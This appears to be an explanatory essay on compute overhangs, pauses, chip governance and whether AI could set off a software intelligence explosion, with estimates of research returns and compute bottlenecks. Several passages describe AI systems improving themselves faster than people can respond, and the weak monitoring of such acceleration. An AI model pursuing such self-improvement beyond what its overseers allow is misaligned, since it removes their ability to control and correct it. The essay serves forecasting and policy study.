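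Hippke's result may not apply to modern AI. The overhang shrank on very slow machines, which can't do much with any algorithm. A chess program based on a neural network needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines could not run such a network at all. Language models depend on specialised chips, and Hippke concluded that if advanced AI does too, most of the world's older computers will not add to the overhang.

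### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Some people use the idea of an overhang to argue against pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates their argument with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban. When it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models, and AI very quickly reaches the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers, who have spent five years studying old models, then have little time to study each new one, and society has little time to adapt.

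Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. He thought that if AGI came sooner, there would be less of a compute overhang, so the later rise to superhuman AI would probably be slower. People would then have more time to solve the safety problem and adapt.

Recent growth rates suggest that a pause would build up a smaller overhang than this argument implies. Computing per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, so in five years it would grow by a factor of

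1.49⁵ ≈ 7.

A developer with the same budget as before the ban could train with seven times as much compute. Training compute normally grows fivefold a year, so this equals about 15 months of normal growth. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, and companies would have less reason to spend if they could not build better models. They might still buy chips to run the models they had. If the computing power of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 100-fold in five years. That equals almost three years of normal growth in training compute, so hardware alone would still not return AI to its old trend.

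AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for cases where an outside event stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then quickly caught up with the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Engineers had by then developed jet engines for aircraft. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

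The article also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, where commenters discussed the US Navy between the world wars. The navy's growth may have followed a somewhat similar pattern, but that of the other great powers' navies did not. A country's total naval tonnage also depends mostly on the international situation, so this is poor evidence about technology.

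The progress curve for optical cables looks even more like an overhang. Progress slowed because engineers needed three changes to work together before they could build the next generation, then rapidly returned to the old trend. AI Impacts set this case aside because it was studying what happens after a ban, and this delay had a technical cause. But the case is more relevant to Shulman and Sandberg's argument than the speed record is, because they were worried about a technical problem that holds a field back for years. It shows that progress can catch up quickly once engineers solve such a problem, but not that cheaper hardware causes the catch-up.

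AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs after bans are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. A ban also drives away investors and discourages students from entering the field. A ban on AI would probably slow progress in chips too, because AI developers are among the chip makers' main customers.

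The search gives some reason to doubt that AI would catch up rapidly after a pause, but AI could be an exception because developers can often get a better model just by using a known method with more compute. In many other fields, engineers make progress mainly by working on the technology itself, and a better input can't replace the years of work they missed.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that developers should race ahead to prevent an overhang. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that progress could be sudden even if AI always used a large share of the world's computing power. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual, but it happened too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough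 to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, a thousand smarter AIs might be thinking much faster than humans do. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

They add that if training takes most of the computing power, racing ahead will not prevent an overhang, because the hardware can run copies of the AI once training ends. They also doubt that a rapid series of ever smarter AIs would teach developers how to give an AI the goals they intend. Altman still rushed to build far more computing hardware, which they take as evidence that his argument was only an excuse.

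Their point about training is hard to dispute because it follows from how developers build language models now. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker because it comes from a single episode in evolution, and we can't infer from it at what level an AI would start to make such discoveries. Altman's later behaviour is some evidence about his motives, but it doesn't refute his argument.

The strength of Altman's argument also depends on the kind of pause. An overhang builds up only if companies keep designing cheaper chips and making more of them, so a pause that also restricted chip production would prevent most of it.

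### Abilities that developers have not yet brought out

A sudden jump could also come from abilities that developers have not yet brought out in existing models, which researchers call a capability overhang. Better prompts, better tools or further training can reveal these abilities, often on hardware that the developers already own.

A recent example is the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Humans can solve every game in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions. The foundation uses the first harness to compare models from different companies. The second uses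 features that OpenAI designed to manage the information a model works with during a long task.

The scores are for the same model on the same day, so newer chips can't explain the difference. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated what the model could do. Developers usually test a model before release, but someone may build a better harness for it afterwards, which could make it more dangerous without further training. A rule that applied only to large training runs would not cover such a change.

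The result doesn't show that a good harness can make up for a weak model. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, according to a revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Newer models had therefore produced most of the improvement before OpenAI's features added the rest. The two scores also don't show how much compute the model used with each harness, so extra computation may account for part of the gap. Both scores come from one set of games. The foundation says it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

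A capability overhang would be more serious if hardware were also plentiful. A company that discovered a better harness could give it to every running copy of a model within hours, and the more copies there were, the greater the effect would be.

### Why people still want limits on chips

Many people who reject the hardware-only scenario, in which computing power alone is enough to produce superhuman AI, still want governments to limit AI chips. These views are consistent because limiting chips works as long as computing power is necessary, even if it isn't enough.

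Chips are also easier to control than the other things developers need, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone with an algorithm or a dataset can copy it and send it abroad almost for free. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and stop particular buyers from getting them. Officials can also detect large data centres such as Colossus. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

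Governments could use this control to find out who is training the most powerful models, enforce safety rules, and direct computing power towards research they consider useful. Sastry and colleagues warn that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the chips. They also expect limits on compute to become less effective as algorithms improve.

Suppose that an agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After five years, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of

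3⁵ × 10²⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

would have achieved at the start. Progress under a limit would probably be slower than this, because some of the largest past gains in efficiency appeared only at very large scale. Governments would still have to keep lowering the limit to hold AI at the same level.

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to deal with this problem. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because limits on chips alone would become less effective over time.

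The restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce, since a few people can work on an algorithm without using enough electricity for anyone to notice. But leaving them out could make the overhang worse. If an agreement limited only training runs, companies could keep improving their algorithms and buying chips to run their existing models. As soon as the agreement ended, they could combine the new algorithms with the new chips in a single very large training run.

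## Could AI improve itself rapidly without new hardware?

AI might improve itself rapidly on the chips that already exist. If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, a company could use them to find better algorithms, run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, and repeat the cycle. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It is the reverse of the hardware-only scenario, because AI's abilities would rise suddenly while the stock of chips stayed about the same. The process would stall if good ideas became hard to find too quickly, or if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. Nobody has measured either limit well. The evidence up to September 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but probably not yet enough for the process to sustain itself.

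### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

- AI could improve the software of AI, including its algorithms and training data.
- AI could design better chips, on which later AI would run.
- AI could help to build more chip factories, which would increase the number of chips.

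The software feedback loop could be the fastest. A company that finds a more efficient way to run its models can install it on all its machines, perhaps within hours. If the company finds a better way to train models, it first has to train a new one, which can take weeks or months. Neither kind of improvement requires new chips.

A better chip design doesn't help until the chips have been made and installed, so each round of improvement takes longer than it does with software. Expanding production takes even longer, because a chip factory takes years to build.

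In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a further loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI better. They think this is plainly happening inside AI companies already, but they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

More chips would shorten every round of software improvement. But if the stock of chips grows by the same percentage each year, that growth alone can't make progress accelerate indefinitely. The acceleration would have to come from the software, or from a rising growth rate in the stock of chips.

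### When progress speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. But if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

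Daniel Eth and Davidson express this balance as a single number, *r*, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. To double efficiency, the total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the last. If AI does all the research, twice as many researchers are available to do that work. The next doubling then takes

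2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
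| 1 | as long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

If *r* were 2, software would become about a thousand times as efficient in 20 months, and in theory it would go through infinitely many doublings soon afterwards. If *r* were 1.2, reaching that point would take more than four and a half years. In reality, *r* would fall as the software approached the best possible design, so the explosion would end.

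Even if *r* is below 1, research might become much faster when AI first takes it over, because a company could suddenly add a huge number of researchers. Progress would then slow from that higher speed, but the initial jump could still be dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that AI does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the earlier stage, when some tasks still need people. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because research requires all of the tasks, the remaining human work would slow a company down even if its AI became very cheap to run. The model does not account for shortages of computing power.

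### What past research suggests about *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that language-model algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They put the growth of research effort at about threefold as well, since the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives

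ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1,

which is exactly on the threshold. Small changes in the inputs tip the result either way. If research effort only doubled each year, *r* would be about 1.6. If effort tripled but algorithms became only twice as efficient, it would be about 0.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) report estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates range from below 1 to above it. The data are also poor, because researchers don't have good measures of how much effort went into past discoveries or how much those discoveries improved the software. The figures support Eth and Davidson's view that a software intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but they don't show that one is likely.

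All such estimates come from a period when humans did most of the research. They are a good guide to the future only if AI systems doing research run out of ideas at about the same rate as humans did.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of chip density that people often cite as evidence that technology improves exponentially, depended on a growing number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If intelligence is like chip density, each improvement a machine made to itself would be harder than the last, and its progress would slow.

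The usual answer is that the 18-fold increase has to be compared with what it achieved. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades or so. An 18-fold increase is only about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of research effort brought

20 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8

doublings of chip density. This corresponds roughly to an *r* of almost 5, well above the threshold of 1. Ideas did become harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. Human researchers could not turn denser chips directly into more human researchers. In a software intelligence explosion, every gain in efficiency would allow more AI researchers to work.

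This answer shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. But software may not behave like chips, and the estimates of *r* for AI software are much lower. Chip density also isn't a measure of intelligence. Thorstad's objection would succeed if *r* for AI software were below 1 or soon fell below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why a fast start might be followed by a slowdown. First, some kinds of improvement have a low limit. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Second, AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others, and by Amdahl's law the remaining parts would then limit the gain for the whole. They call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

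### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. A software intelligence explosion might therefore produce millions of automated researchers that have to wait for the same computers, a problem known as the compute bottleneck.

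How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and even unlimited researchers can't fully make up for it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the standard formula becomes

research output = 1 ÷ (0.5/compute + 0.5/labour).

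If compute, labour and output all start at 1, and the company multiplies its labour by ten while its compute stays fixed, output rises to about 1.8. A hundred times as much labour raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour would raise it only to 2, which means research would go twice as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, the explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They find this condition fairly implausible because it would mean human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

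### Two calculations with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during that time, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their budgets. If labour and compute were complements, the companies would have needed to keep the two roughly in balance, and the share of wages would have risen. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute.

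In a second calculation, they counted experiments instead of FLOP. A test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to how a method works in a very large one, and the largest models have grown enormously. Although each FLOP became cheaper, an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive compared with wages. The companies spent a larger share of their money on compute, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

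Both calculations use the same companies and the same spending, but an explosion is plausible in one and very unlikely in the other. The dispute is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data can't settle it, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not matter much, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive.

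They propose a more direct test, in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compares the teams' progress. This would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of extra staff could reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How high is the ceiling?

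Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He shows that even if labour and compute are complements, the limit on progress may be very high. In one example he takes an elasticity of about 0.83, which makes the inputs only mildly complementary. With equal weights, unlimited labour then multiplies the speed of research by

2⁵ = 32,

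compared with 2 in the earlier example. Davidson rounds this to about 30. A company that reached this speed would make a year's progress in about 12 days. The bottleneck would prevent infinite acceleration, but people would have little time to respond.

The ceiling also depends on how much labour and compute a company has at the start. Suppose compute is 1 but labour is only 0.1 in the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, because the company has bought chips much faster than it has hired people. Its output is then about 0.18. Unlimited labour still raises output to 2, which is now an 11-fold gain instead of a doubling. Training compute has grown faster than the number of staff at AI companies, so they may be shorter of good researchers than of chips. If they are instead shorter of chips, the gain would be less than a doubling.

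More capable researchers could also get more out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers who can predict how a method will work in the largest models from experiments a thousandth of the size. They can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. If AI could learn as much from experiments a ten-thousandth of the size, it could run ten times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant, so their result does not rule out AI escaping the bottleneck this way.

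Both sides point to a real feature of AI research. Researchers with better judgement need fewer experiments, but they eventually have to test whether a method works at full size. A formula with one fixed elasticity is a poor guide to what happens when the number of researchers grows a millionfold, because nobody has observed growth close to that.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

A company could find much better algorithms and still lack the hardware to benefit from them. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the amount of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show why this matters. In the usual one, ability is the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

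ability = *A* × *T*.

If *A* and *T* are both 10, ability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 while compute stays fixed raises ability to 10,000. In the other formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*.

If both are 10, ability is again 100, but raising *A* to 1,000 now changes nothing. A software intelligence explosion would stop once the available computers were too limited for better algorithms to increase ability.

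The second formula is an extreme case. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to do such runs. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, although university researchers with small budgets do so to some extent. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might turn to such methods and keep making progress. We can't tell from past AI progress how far they would get, because compute was growing the whole time.

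### What AI contributed to AI research by mid-2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a company. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate of their own gain was fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

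Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives it a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models,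 the kind of difficulty that makes large experiments necessary.

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments in real research sessions when the human had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This suggests that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had done badly.

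These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model it is measuring, and they are mostly about labour. On compute, Anthropic says that progress depends largely on how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. It acknowledges that a shortage of chips, electricity or fast connections between chips could become the main limit on AI progress. But it does not expect progress to stall, because all the abilities it measures are still improving at the usual rate.

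### Easy gains and hard gains

METR got less impressive results in a test based on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements together made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

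METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, and let each spend up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Extra spending on human work kept producing gains for longer.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's 52-fold gain because Anthropic's program still had many easy improvements left, while people had already found most of the easy ones in NanoGPT. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. They are responding to a common view that agents so far find only the easy improvements, or low-hanging fruit. If that remains true, running many more agents could soon yield very little, even for companies with plenty of chips. But the NanoGPT test covers only six models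 and one task, and better models may find harder improvements.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more human researchers or more training compute. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. In past data, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, raised a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One extra point then requires algorithms that are about

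1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

more efficient. They also took the return to research, which plays the same part as *r*, to be 1. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

For the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the earlier date and made them four times as productive by 2026, as Anthropic's staff had estimated. Spread over 16 points, this is

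4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The true gain is probably smaller. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain comes to about 4% a point. Researchers' work is also only one of the things that research needs, so making them faster increases its output by less.

However, the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho has guessed, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would pass it. But research effort may also be growing much faster than before, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying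 which numbers would settle the question.

The gain from each extra point also seems to be rising, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill list data, compute and the limits of AI's research skills as possible bottlenecks. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

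The speed of progress alone will not show whether the threshold has been passed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, in which the number of cases grows if each patient infects more than one other person. The "reproduction number" of self-improvement is above the threshold of 1 if the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. An epidemic can begin while there are still few cases, and self-improvement could pass the threshold before anyone noticed faster progress. AI can also improve quickly without passing it, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

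### How large an explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. The chance of fitting more than ten years into one is about 20%, according to a summary of the paper. These are guesses about what would happen once AI did all the work of AI research.

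A year of progress here means the recent rate from better software and more compute together, although the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, three years of progress is a factor of about

15³ ≈ 3,400.

At the usual threefold rate, achieving this through better algorithms alone would take more than seven years. Any growth in the number of chips during the explosion would add to the gain.

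Other forecasters have been more doubtful about a large near-term acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records whether effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median forecaster at 8%. These numbers do not contradict Forethought's, because METR's question had a deadline and did not assume that AI had already taken over research.

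Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration would make misaligned AI more dangerous, because developers and governments would have less time to put safeguards in place. It could also turn one company's or country's small lead into a very large one. Chip sales would give little warning of an acceleration, since a company could achieve it with chips it already owned. Outsiders would instead need to know how fast the company's algorithms were improving, how much its models contributed to research, and how it divided its compute between running AI researchers and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers.
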